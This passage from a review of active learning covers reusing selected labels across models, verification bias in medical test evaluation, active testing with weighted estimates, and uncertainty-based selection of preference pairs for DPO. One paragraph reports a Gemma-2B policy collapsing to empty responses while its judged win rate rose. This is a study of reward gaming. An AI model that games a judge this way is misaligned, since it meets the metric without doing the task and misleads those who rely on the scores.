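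Two studies of larger language models found similar results, although they selected existing training text rather than cases for people to label. In *SPICE* (2026), small models chose fine-tuning data for models from the same family with over 70 billion parameters, and training on the tenth they chose worked at least as well as training on all the data. But Qwen2-7B did better with data it chose itself than with data chosen by LLaMA2-7B, a model of the same size from another family. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), small models selected pretraining text for a model with 760 million parameters. The benefit over random text began to shrink only when the small model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

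Results on the carmakers' problem have also been encouraging. Frickenstein and colleagues tested 28 pairs of image models, and in 25 of them the successor did better when trained on images chosen by the other model than on random ones. Most pairs were tested on outlining objects, scored as the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the types of object. On street scenes, a successor built on the ResNet-50 network scored 71.2% with random images, 73.7% with images it chose itself and 74.4% with images chosen by the smaller ResNet-18.

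The largest model, Xception-65, was often the worst at choosing images for other models. Frickenstein and colleagues suggest that its uncertainty scores were too close together to separate useful images from the rest, but didn't test this directly. The models in the outlining task had all been pretrained on the same image collection and had the same final layers, so these pairs were less different than you might expect from their names.

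### The training method can matter more than the architecture

Hahn, Huseljic and colleagues, in *General Reusability* (2024), found a much larger loss from reusing labels between networks of similar design. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the training method. In semi-supervised training, a network also learns from its own guesses about unlabeled images. In self-supervised training, it first learns, without labels, to recognize altered copies of the same image.

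The table shows the accuracy of a successor, a wider network of a related design, on 3,000 labeled images. Two ResNet-18 networks chose images using BADGE, one with ordinary training and one with both newer methods.

| Successor's training | Random images | Choice of ordinary network | Choice of network with both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 79.1% | 69.8% |
| Semi-supervised | 87.2% | 87.4% | 85.9% |
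| Self-supervised | 77.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| Both | 88.1% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

The network with both methods reached 92.8% when trained on the images it chose, against 78.4% for the ordinary network, so a standard evaluation would have favored it. But an ordinary successor trained on those same images scored 6 points lower than one trained on randomly chosen images. The choices worked well only for a successor that also used both methods. A network that learns common patterns from unlabeled images probably needs few labels for typical cases, whereas an ordinary successor still needs them.

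Hahn and colleagues propose judging a selection by how much it improves on random selection, averaged across many known models. In their tests, which used only one dataset, this average predicted new networks' performance better than the acquisition model's own accuracy did.

### How different is too different?

Researchers broadly agree that changing models can reduce the benefit of active learning, but they disagree about how different the two models must be before the benefit disappears. Lowell and colleagues found that switching between ordinary text classifiers often eliminated the benefit, while Jelenić and colleagues see no significant risk in switching between pretrained models, especially with more labels. Models can differ in size, architecture, pretraining or training method, and most of these studies changed several of these at once.

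A decisive experiment would change them one at a time. Researchers would fix the pool, the starting sample and the acquisition model, then train successors that differ only in their random starting weights, only in size, and so on. Each successor would train on three equally large datasets: random cases, the acquisition model's choices and its own choices. Two differences matter:

remaining benefit = accuracy on the other model's choices − accuracy on random cases

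cost of switching = accuracy on its own choices − accuracy on the other model's choices

For the LSTM on movie reviews, the remaining benefit was −2.1 points and the loss from switching was 1.9 points. The successors that differ only in their starting weights are a necessary control, because even two copies of one network may select different cases. The models are too different to reuse labels once the remaining benefit falls to zero, and that point could vary with the task, the selection method and the number of labels. The researchers would also need to report accuracy on rare groups separately, because a successor could inherit a gap in the labels that hardly changes its average accuracy.

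## Can accuracy be measured on cases that a model chose?

In most of the trials described so far, researchers could test their models on cases that already had labels. A hospital or platform has to pay for its test labels, so it may be tempted to test a model on the cases that an earlier model chose for training. A similar mistake in evaluating diagnostic tests is called verification bias. Doctors often give the definitive test only to some patients, selected largely on the result of a cheaper first test. If they then judge the first test on those patients alone, they get its accuracy wrong.

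### Patients who never get the definitive test

Suppose 1,000 patients take a first test and 100 of them are ill. The test is positive for 80% of the ill patients (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of the healthy ones (its specificity). Doctors then biopsy all 170 patients who test positive, but only 83 of the 830 who test negative, chosen at random.

| First test | Ill | Healthy | Ill, with biopsy | Healthy, with biopsy |
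|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |

The test misses one ill patient in five and gives a false positive for one healthy patient in ten, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Among patients who had a biopsy, however, the sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%, and the specificity 81/171, or 47%.

Each negative patient who had a biopsy represents ten negative patients. Counting each biopsied negative patient ten times gives 20 ill and 810 healthy patients with a negative result, which restores the sensitivity to 80/100 and the specificity to 810/900.

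Begg and Greenes published a general version of this correction in 1983. It takes the share of ill patients among those with a given result who had the definitive test, and applies it to everyone with that result:

sensitivity = P(+) × P(ill | +, verified) / [ P(+) × P(ill | +, verified) + P(−) × P(ill | −, verified) ]

In the example, the term for positive results is 0.17 × 80/170 = 0.08 and the term for negative results is 0.83 × 2/83 = 0.02, so the sensitivity is 0.08/0.10, or 80%.

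The correction assumes that, among patients with the same first result, ill and healthy patients are equally likely to get the definitive test. Doctors often break this assumption for good reasons. If they choose the 83 negative patients by symptoms, they might find 10 ill patients instead of 2. The correction would then count each of these 10 patients ten times, giving 100 missed patients and a sensitivity of 44%. If the hospital has recorded the symptoms, it can apply the correction separately to patients with similar symptoms.

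### A needle test for breast cancer

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) uses data on 1,820 breast tumors from a French cancer center. In the first test, doctors drew cells from the tumor with a thin needle and looked at them under a microscope. The definitive test was histology, an examination of the tissue itself. Doctors ordered histology for 804 of the 842 tumors with a positive needle test, but for only 139 of the 771 with a negative one.

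Ignoring this difference gives the needle test a sensitivity of 97%, but Begg and Greenes's correction lowers it to 86%. Specificity stays at 99.8% because histology contradicted only one positive result.

The corrected figure may be too low. Histology found 24 cancers among the 139 negative tumors it covered, so the correction assumes about 109 more among the other 632. But 472 of those 632 had follow-up imaging, which found only one cancer. Although imaging is less reliable than histology, it seems unlikely to have missed that many. More plausibly, doctors ordered histology when a scan or physical examination looked suspicious despite the negative needle test. If so, the true sensitivity is probably between the two figures.

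Even when the assumption holds, the correction can depend on very few patients. In the example with 1,000 patients, about 12% of random samples of 83 negative patients would include none of the 20 ill ones, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a real case. A study of a self-administered swab test for cervical cancer had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 122 women who had the definitive examination. One missed cancer among them would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

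Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies with 5,000 patients, of whom 10% got the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of only 100 patients who all got the definitive test would have been about as precise.

Verification bias is common. A review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*. It also affects research on medical AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations. Only seven looked up women with negative results in a cancer registry. The other six counted only the cancers that screening found, so they could not detect a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. For thyroid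 nodules, *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* warns that AI trained and tested only on patients who had surgery probably looks better than it would in ordinary practice.

### Test sets made of uncertain cases

A test set chosen by uncertainty has a similar problem. Suppose 90% of a platform's posts are clear and 10% are borderline, but half of the test set is borderline because a model picked it. The platform uses this test set to compare two classifiers, A and B.

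| | Share of all posts | Share of test set | Harmful | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear posts | 90% | 50% | 2% | 99% | 97% |
| Borderline posts | 10% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| **All posts** | | | 6.8% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| **Test set** | | | 26% | 79.5% | 83.5% |

Harmful posts are almost four times as common in the test set as on the platform. Both classifiers look much worse than they are, and B appears better than A although A makes fewer mistakes on the platform as a whole. The platform might still prefer B if it cares most about borderline posts, but it should make that choice knowingly.

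A test set of uncertain cases can also make a classifier look better than it is, because it leaves out posts that the classifier is confidently wrong about. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) expect that such test sets will usually overestimate error. They warn that the overestimate is larger for overconfident models, which makes it hard to choose between models.

A test set can also understate the accuracy of the model that chose it. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong about 10% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated. If engineers keep only the cases that one classifier gets wrong, that classifier scores 0% on them, while the other still scores about 90%.

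Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a milder version of this with 18 language models and four datasets. They used each model in turn as a filter, removing the questions that simple classifiers could answer using the model's internal features. This filtering relies on the correct answers, so it isn't uncertainty sampling. Models did much worse when they shared a pretrained network with the filter. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues tested the same models on the unfiltered questions, so the filter caused these changes.

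Some of the changes in ranking were probably due to chance. In one task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Most scored 80–90% on the full set of questions, but none scored above 45% on the questions left by the strongest filter, where guessing would give about 33%. When scores are that close, a few questions can change the order. The filters also kept too many questions on which annotators disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on the least reliable labels.

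### Using fewer labels to measure error

A test set with too many borderline posts is useful if the platform knows how it was put together. In the example, counting each clear post 1.8 times (90/50) and each borderline post 0.2 times (10/50) gives the right accuracy for both classifiers.

The weighted estimate can be more precise than one from a random sample. The estimate of A's accuracy would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points with 200 random labels, but by only about 1.0 with 100 clear and 100 borderline posts, correctly weighted. A random sample would need about 450 labels to do as well, because most of them would go to posts that A almost always gets right.

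Active testing applies this idea to individual cases. Kossen and colleagues use a second model, called a surrogate, to estimate how likely the tested model is to be wrong about each case. To measure accuracy, they set

chance of selection ∝ 1 − (surrogate's probability for the tested model's answer)

If the tested model labels a scan "tumor" and the surrogate gives that label a probability of 0.40, the scan gets a score of 0.60. A second scan whose label gets a probability of 0.98 has a score of 0.02, so the first scan is 30 times as likely to be selected. The LURE weights then correct for these unequal chances. Every case keeps a small minimum chance of selection, which limits how large the weights can get.

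In the experiments with large training sets, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random choice on the simpler image collections, and about half as many on one with 100 classes. The surrogates in these experiments were committees of networks. Using the tested model's own uncertainty instead of a surrogate was less reliable, and in one experiment with little training data it did worse than random choice, probably because the model was confident about some of its worst mistakes.

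BALD, which selects cases whose uncertainty more labels would reduce, also did worse than plain entropy. A model may learn nothing from an ambiguous case, but its mistakes on such cases still count toward its error rate, so the best cases for training are not always the best for testing.

### Active testing of language models

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made the method practical for large models by reducing the computation it needs. Their surrogate was a language model given a few labeled examples in its prompt, with no further training. On four text classification tasks, the method reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with choosing cases at random. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even when testing a model ten times as large.

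Active testing clearly failed on one dataset, a set of movie reviews. The researchers found wrong labels on 67% of the 136 reviews where the tested model had the largest losses. Active testing had been selecting labeling mistakes and counting them as the model's mistakes. After the researchers removed these reviews, active testing worked well again. The selection rule had increased the effect of labeling mistakes that were already in the dataset.

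Results were worse when models wrote longer answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two versions of the weighted method on four benchmarks, and neither beat random choice on any of them. They attribute this to the weights. If the surrogate is confident about a question that the tested model gets wrong, that question is unlikely to be selected, but when it is, its large weight can dominate the estimate.

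Their alternative is closer to the example with clear and borderline posts. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and a program sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary. It then picks questions at random within each group:

labels for group h ∝ N_h × ( √(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75 )

N_h is the number of questions in the group, and p_h is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The square root is never larger than 0.5, so a question in one group can be at most about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as one in another, apart from rounding. The sample therefore stays fairly close to a random one, and no weight gets very large. On average, this method saved 22.9% of the labels, which is useful but much less than the savings on images in 2021.

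*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* also found that random choice beat the older weighted method on two collections of images. Its solution is to have a strong existing model predict the label of every test case. These predictions give a rough loss for each case, and the human labels are needed only to correct it:

corrected loss = true loss − λ × (predicted loss − average predicted loss)

The last term averages to zero over the whole pool, so subtracting it doesn't change the average loss. If the predictions are good, the corrected losses vary less, and a few large weights distort the estimate less. The new method had a lower median error than random choice on both image collections with λ set to 0.5, but did no better than random choice on one of them with λ set to 1.

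### What ready-made benchmarks leave out

Margatina and Aletras (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that simulations on already labeled datasets can make active learning look better or worse than it would be in practice.

Uncertainty sampling can look worse in a simulation than it would in a real project because the people who build benchmarks often clean them first. For example, Berrada and colleagues tested models on about 2,200 of the 4,800 sentences in a financial news collection, those on which all the annotators had agreed. A cleaned pool is more uniform than raw data, so a random sample may already cover it well. Other benchmarks contain garbled or mislabeled items, which uncertainty sampling tends to pick. Staff on a real project could notice these items and throw them out, but in a simulation the model trains on them.

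Active learning can look better than it should because many benchmarks have equally common classes, and researchers often build a balanced starting sample using hidden labels that a real project wouldn't have. Benchmarks also rarely show how data change over time, and simulations treat every label as equally expensive.

Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulations are more likely to underestimate active learning than to overestimate it. Whether they are right probably depends on the task. They may well be right for rare abuse, since Kirk and colleagues found larger gains as abuse became rarer, and a balanced benchmark would not show this. For scans on which specialists disagree, simulations may be too optimistic.

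Simulations also don't count the labels needed for the test set. *Why isn't Active Learning Widely Adopted?* (Broyelle, 2021) describes this as a major flaw in publications on active learning. Suppose active learning cuts the number of training labels from 2,000 to 1,000, but the project also needs labels for 1,000 randomly chosen test cases. The total falls from 3,000 to 2,000, so the project saves a third of its labels instead of half.

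### The price of a random test set

Broyelle advises testing on random samples if the project can afford them. This is a good answer to most of the problems above, because a random test set needs no weights or surrogate and doesn't favor the model that chose the training data. The hospital can also reuse the test set when it replaces its network.

The cost depends on what the project wants to measure. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, compare accuracy with recall, which is another name for sensitivity. For a standard error of w, the number of random labels needed is roughly

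- for accuracy: accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / w²
- for recall: recall × (1 − recall) / (w² × share of cases in the category)

Measuring an accuracy of 95% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 labels, however rare harmful posts are. Measuring a recall of 80% with a standard error of five points takes 64 harmful posts. If 1% of posts are harmful, a platform needs about 6,400 random labels to find that many. For hateful threats, which made up 0.017% of OpenAI's sample of user prompts, it would need about 376,000. High accuracy is little evidence that a classifier detects these threats, because one that never flags anything would be right about 99.98% of the time.

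Labeling everything the classifier flags isn't enough to measure recall. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts are harmful, and the classifier flags 1,000 posts, including 80 of the harmful ones. People label all 1,000, plus a random sample of 1,000 from the 99,000 it didn't flag. About 82% of the time, the sample includes none of the 20 harmful posts the classifier missed, so the estimated recall is 100%. If the sample includes one, it counts as 99 missed posts, and the estimate drops to 45%. No possible result is close to the true 80%. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical screening.

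Marchant and Rubinstein reduce the number of labels needed by selecting cases in stages with known probabilities. After each stage, they use the new labels to re-estimate where the informative cases are and adjust the probabilities to match. Their method matched or beat the alternatives, including random choice, in six of seven tests. But *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) points out that earlier methods of this kind either needed hundreds or thousands of labels to start or assumed that thousands would be available.

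These methods also depend on scores that give some hint of where the missed cases are. Suppose 16 of the 20 missed posts are among the 2,000 unflagged posts with the highest scores. Labeling those 2,000 finds all 16, so the platform learns that recall is at most 80/96, or 83%. The other four are among the remaining 97,000. If 1,000 random labels from that group turn up nothing harmful, the group could still contain up to about 290 harmful posts at the usual 95% confidence level, and recall could be as low as 21%. Narrowing that range requires many more random labels, or a way to find harmful posts that doesn't depend on the classifier's scores.

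## What trials of uncertainty-chosen feedback found in language models

In trials that chose preference data by uncertainty, results ranged from clearly worse than random choice to a reported tenfold reduction in the labels needed. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the labels are for and which models wrote the responses. In almost all of the recent trials, models judged the responses in place of people.

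### Early trials

Before anyone trained chatbots on human preferences, Christiano and colleagues had people compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). The program picked the pairs on which a committee of reward models disagreed most. In tests with simulated labels, this rule did worse than random choice on some tasks.

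In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving used disagreement within a committee of reward models to choose which examples people should label. This did no better than choosing at random, and the committee's disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Chemists later ran into a similar problem with committees of pretrained interatomic potentials.

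Two trials from 2024 had more favorable results. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew and colleagues chose prompts and response pairs for DPO and reported faster learning than with random choice. Melo and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement alone led to redundant selections, like neighboring slices of a scan. After they added a reward for variety among the prompts, their method needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of stored human preferences.

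### Random choice in online DPO

In online DPO, the policy writes new responses at every step, a judge labels some of them, and the policy trains on those labels. Giyeong Oh, Junghyun Lee and colleagues tested active learning in this setting in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, with a rule based on Muldrew's. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions.

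The rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, estimated from M sampled responses:

entropy(x) ≈ −(1/M) Σ_m log π(y_m | x)

It then selects the pairs from these prompts whose responses differ most in implicit reward, the score DPO derives from the policy's probabilities. This second step is the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because it favors pairs where the implicit reward already clearly favors one response.

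The size of a DPO update is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the policy gives to the judge's choice. If the policy gives one response a 95% chance of being chosen, this factor is 0.05 when the judge picks that response and 0.95 when the judge picks the other. The average is 0.095 if the judge picks the other response 5% of the time, as predicted. For a predicted tie, the factor is always 0.5. A pair with a confident prediction therefore produces a large update mainly when the prediction is wrong, although the responses in such a pair may also differ more, which could enlarge the update.

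The judges were three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. The same judge supplied the labels and determined the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the trained policy beat the model it started from. Oh and colleagues also tracked average accuracy on standard benchmarks to see whether general abilities suffered. The table shows five of their 27 settings, each averaged over three runs.

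| Prompts and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| General, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
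| General, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 settings. It also won with all three sizes of GPT-5 on general instructions. With two of those sizes, the actively trained policy did slightly worse than the model it had started from.

Active selection did seem to prevent some large drops in performance. On the harmlessness prompts with Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B's benchmark scores fell by an average of 9.55 points with random selection and did not change with active selection. The standard deviation for random selection was 15.9 points. Three runs would give about those numbers if two barely changed and one lost 28 points, so the average drop is probably due to a single collapsed run.

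One such collapse shows that a model used as a judge can favor empty responses. When Gemma-2B was trained on Beaver's labels, its average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 by step 300, and by step 500 every sampled response was empty. Its win rate meanwhile rose above 70%, possibly because an empty response can't be harmful.

This protection against large losses didn't extend to every task. On general instructions, active selection and random choice each had average losses of more than 9 points in three settings. Across all 27 settings, random choice had losses that large in six and active selection in three. With three runs per setting, that difference could easily be chance.

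Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy averaged 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. This delay is a serious drawback if a model supplies the labels. It would matter less with human judges, because a person who needed one minute per pair would take over an hour to label a batch of 64.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's own fresh responses are so informative that a random sample of them is hard to improve on. Their trial is good evidence against the rule they tested, at least for models of this size. It is weaker evidence against using uncertainty in general, because the rule measures how varied the policy's writing is, not doubt about which response people would prefer.

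### Pairs drawn from thirty models

The largest gains over random choice came from a pool with much more variety. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer each of about 60,000 prompts. The models came from 12 families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each selection rule picked two of the 30 responses to every prompt, so the rules chose responses but not prompts. The language model Qwen3-235B then scored both responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions.

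A committee of 20 small networks predicted each response's reward. Their average, plus or minus a multiple of their spread, gave a range of plausible rewards, and these ranges gave a lowest and a highest plausible probability that one response would beat another. Two of the rules use these probabilities in very different ways:

- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest gap between the lowest and highest probability.
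- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest highest probability.

For example, suppose response A has a predicted reward of 3 ± 0.2, B has −3 ± 0.2, and C and D both have 0 ± 2.

| Comparison | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| A beats C | 0.690 | 0.994 | 0.304 |
| C beats D | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.964 |

InfoMax would send responses C and D to the judge, since the committee's scores give almost no indication of which is better. DeltaUCB would send A and B, although the scores make it nearly certain which is better. A third rule, DRTS, draws a random reward from each response's range and pairs a likely best response with a likely worst one.

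The researchers used each set of labels to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The gains below are in percentage points over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy. The quality gap is the judge's average score for the preferred responses minus its average score for the rejected ones, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rule | Quality gap | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
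|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS (two likely best responses) | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Fixed pair of models | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

InfoMax, the purest uncertainty rule, improved the policy only about a third as much as random choice did. It also skewed the data toward responses from smaller, older models. Melikidze and colleagues explain that large recent models almost always scored well, so the committee's uncertainty about them was low, while small models were erratic. Random choice drew from the same responses and used all 30 models about equally, so the selection rule caused the skew.

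DRTS and DeltaUCB did much better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. But uncertainty probably contributed little to this, because the method in the last row of the table gave the largest policy gain without using labels or estimating uncertainty. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes the larger model's is better. Its reward model was poor, however, perhaps because the pairs always came from the same two models.

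Some of the advantage over random choice also depends on tuning and random seeds. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one with the best benchmark results, while random choice had no settings to tune. When they reran DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average policy gains were 11.4 and 10.1 points, still more than twice the gain from random choice. The reward model gains fell to 27.7 and 28.2, the same as random choice within the noise.

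The results also depended on the training method. IPO and SimPO are alternatives to DPO that learn from the same kind of pairs but use different losses. With IPO, DRTS gained 15.8 points and random choice gained 12.3. With SimPO, they gained 18.1 and 16.6, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated runs. InfoMax did badly with both methods, and with IPO it reduced the model's accuracy on grade-school math from 76% to nearly zero.

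### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty worked much better in a trial at Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 varied prompts. For each prompt, the current version of the model generated 16 responses. One hundred small networks, all built on the same large reward model, predicted which response would be preferred in every possible pair, and the researchers selected the pair with the largest variance among the predictions.

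This score targets reducible uncertainty, because it is 0 whenever all members make the same prediction, even if that prediction is a tie. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-scoring pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-scoring pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. Several changes together produced this tenfold reduction in labels. The offline version drew random pairs from the starting model, while the new method also updated the policy continuously and added a small constant to each training signal. The constant stopped the policy from suddenly getting worse partway through training.

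The fairer baseline is the researchers' own online version, which included the same changes but sent the judge two responses picked at random from the 16. Choosing responses by disagreement did better than this baseline, and Asghari and colleagues call the gain from uncertainty enormous. But they show the gain only as curves and don't say how many labels it saved.

They also project a saving of 1,000 times, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This comes from fitting a curve to the win rates:

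win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted to each method. The offline results stop at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends that curve 5,000-fold. This is a guess about how the trend continues, and a small error in b would change the projection a lot.

### Which comparisons teach a reward model most

Two other studies concentrate on the reward model. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a comparison deserves a label only as long as the model can't tell which response is better. Their score is

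score = (uncertainty about the difference in reward) − |estimated difference|

The table applies it to three pairs.

| Pair | Estimated difference | Plausible range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 ± 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 |

The new score picks pair 2. A rule that chooses only by the widest range would pick pair 1, although the better response is already clear. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would pick pair 3, whose estimated difference is closest to zero, although the two responses are already known to be nearly tied.

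In theory, Zhao and Jun's rule could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are d unrelated comparisons, and the true difference in reward is 1 for all of them except one, where it is a small ε. Zhao and Jun prove that a rule based on width alone needs on the order of d/ε² labels to get every comparison right, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, the width rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

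The researchers tested the new score on Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a simple reward model on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, revealing 50 stored labels each round. Over 50 runs, the new score consistently produced more accurate reward models than random choice and four other rules. Uncertainty sampling produced less accurate models at first but later nearly matched the new score.

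However, uncertainty sampling failed badly on artificial data. Zhao and Jun created 100 comparisons, 40 of which were close calls that all depended on the same feature. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on these 40. After 20,000 labels, it had confidently identified the winner in far fewer of the comparisons than any other method, including random choice. All the methods chose from the same comparisons, so the selection rule caused the neglect of the other 60. Zhao and Jun designed the data to produce this problem, so the test doesn't show how common it is.

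Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward, combined with broad coverage of the possible responses. The case for moderate differences is easy to see in a reward model with a single feature whose weight is 1. If two responses differ by d on that feature, the model predicts that the better one wins with probability p = σ(d), and a label gives this much information about the weight:

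information = d² × p(1 − p)

This is 0 when d is 0, because comparing identical responses gives no information about the feature. It rises to 0.20 at d = 1 and peaks at 0.44 around d = 2.4, where the better response has a 92% predicted chance of winning. It then falls to 0.17 at d = 5, where the outcome is almost certain. The most useful comparison in this example is far from a tie, which may be part of the reason why learning is slow at first when near-ties are chosen.

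### Choosing prompts by how much their responses differ

Selection can also decide which prompts deserve labels. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, had a model write five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to predict the winner of every pair. They scored each prompt by

preference variance = average of (p − 0.5)² over all pairs

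The score is high when the reward model is confident, although its name suggests uncertainty. It is 0 if the model predicts a tie for every pair, and about 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.25, if every prediction is 0.95 or 0.05. Uncertainty sampling by margin would favor the prompts that this rule rejects.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO update for a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of this variance. A prompt with very low variance can therefore change the policy only slightly, although high variance doesn't guarantee a large update. The limit is fairly loose, since the variance has to fall eightfold to halve the limit.

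They then trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The table gives win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses.

| Policy and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
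| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

High-variance prompts did best each time, beating randomly chosen prompts by 0.2 to 3.4 points. The reward model that scored the prompts also supplied the labels, so these results don't show what would happen if people disagreed with the model's confident predictions.

In a separate experiment, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The experiment didn't include a random 10% for comparison, so the improvement could partly come from training on less data. UltraFeedback's labels came from an AI model, although the paper calls them human.

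Difficult pairs can also do harm. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that including overly difficult examples from UltraFeedback lowered win rates by 9.4% across four models. This resembles the unlearnable questions in visual question answering, but it isn't direct evidence about uncertainty sampling, because the researchers identified difficult examples by their high loss, which requires knowing the label. A predicted tie has a loss of 0.69 whichever response wins, so a much higher loss means the model favored the response that the judge rejected.

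### Why the results differ

The table compares the main trials.

| Trial | What the rule favors | Source of responses | Judge | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | High-entropy prompts, then large gaps | Current policy | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax | Pairs with uncertain outcomes | 30 models | Qwen3-235B | Worse policies, mixed reward models |
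| Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS and DeltaUCB | Pairs with large gaps | 30 models | Qwen3-235B | Much better with DPO, less so with other methods |
| Asghari and colleagues | Pairs on which a committee disagrees | Current policy | Simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better, size of gain unclear |
| Zhao and Jun | Pairs whose winner is still unclear | Stored responses | Stored human choices | Better reward models |
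| Guo and colleagues | Prompts with large gaps | Starting policy | Reward model | Slightly better |

One likely explanation is that a labeled pair can both teach a reward model what people prefer and give the policy an example to imitate. Uncertain pairs are useful for teaching the reward model, but they make poor examples if the two responses are about equally good, because the policy then learns to prefer one over the other for little reason.

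DPO uses the same pairs to learn preferences and to train the policy, but Asghari's method largely separates the two. The judge labels the uncertain pairs, and the reward model learns from those labels. The policy then trains on the reward model's predictions. About three quarters of its training pairs are ones the judge never saw, chosen because their predicted rewards are far apart. This might be how the method benefits from uncertainty without giving the policy mostly ambiguous examples.

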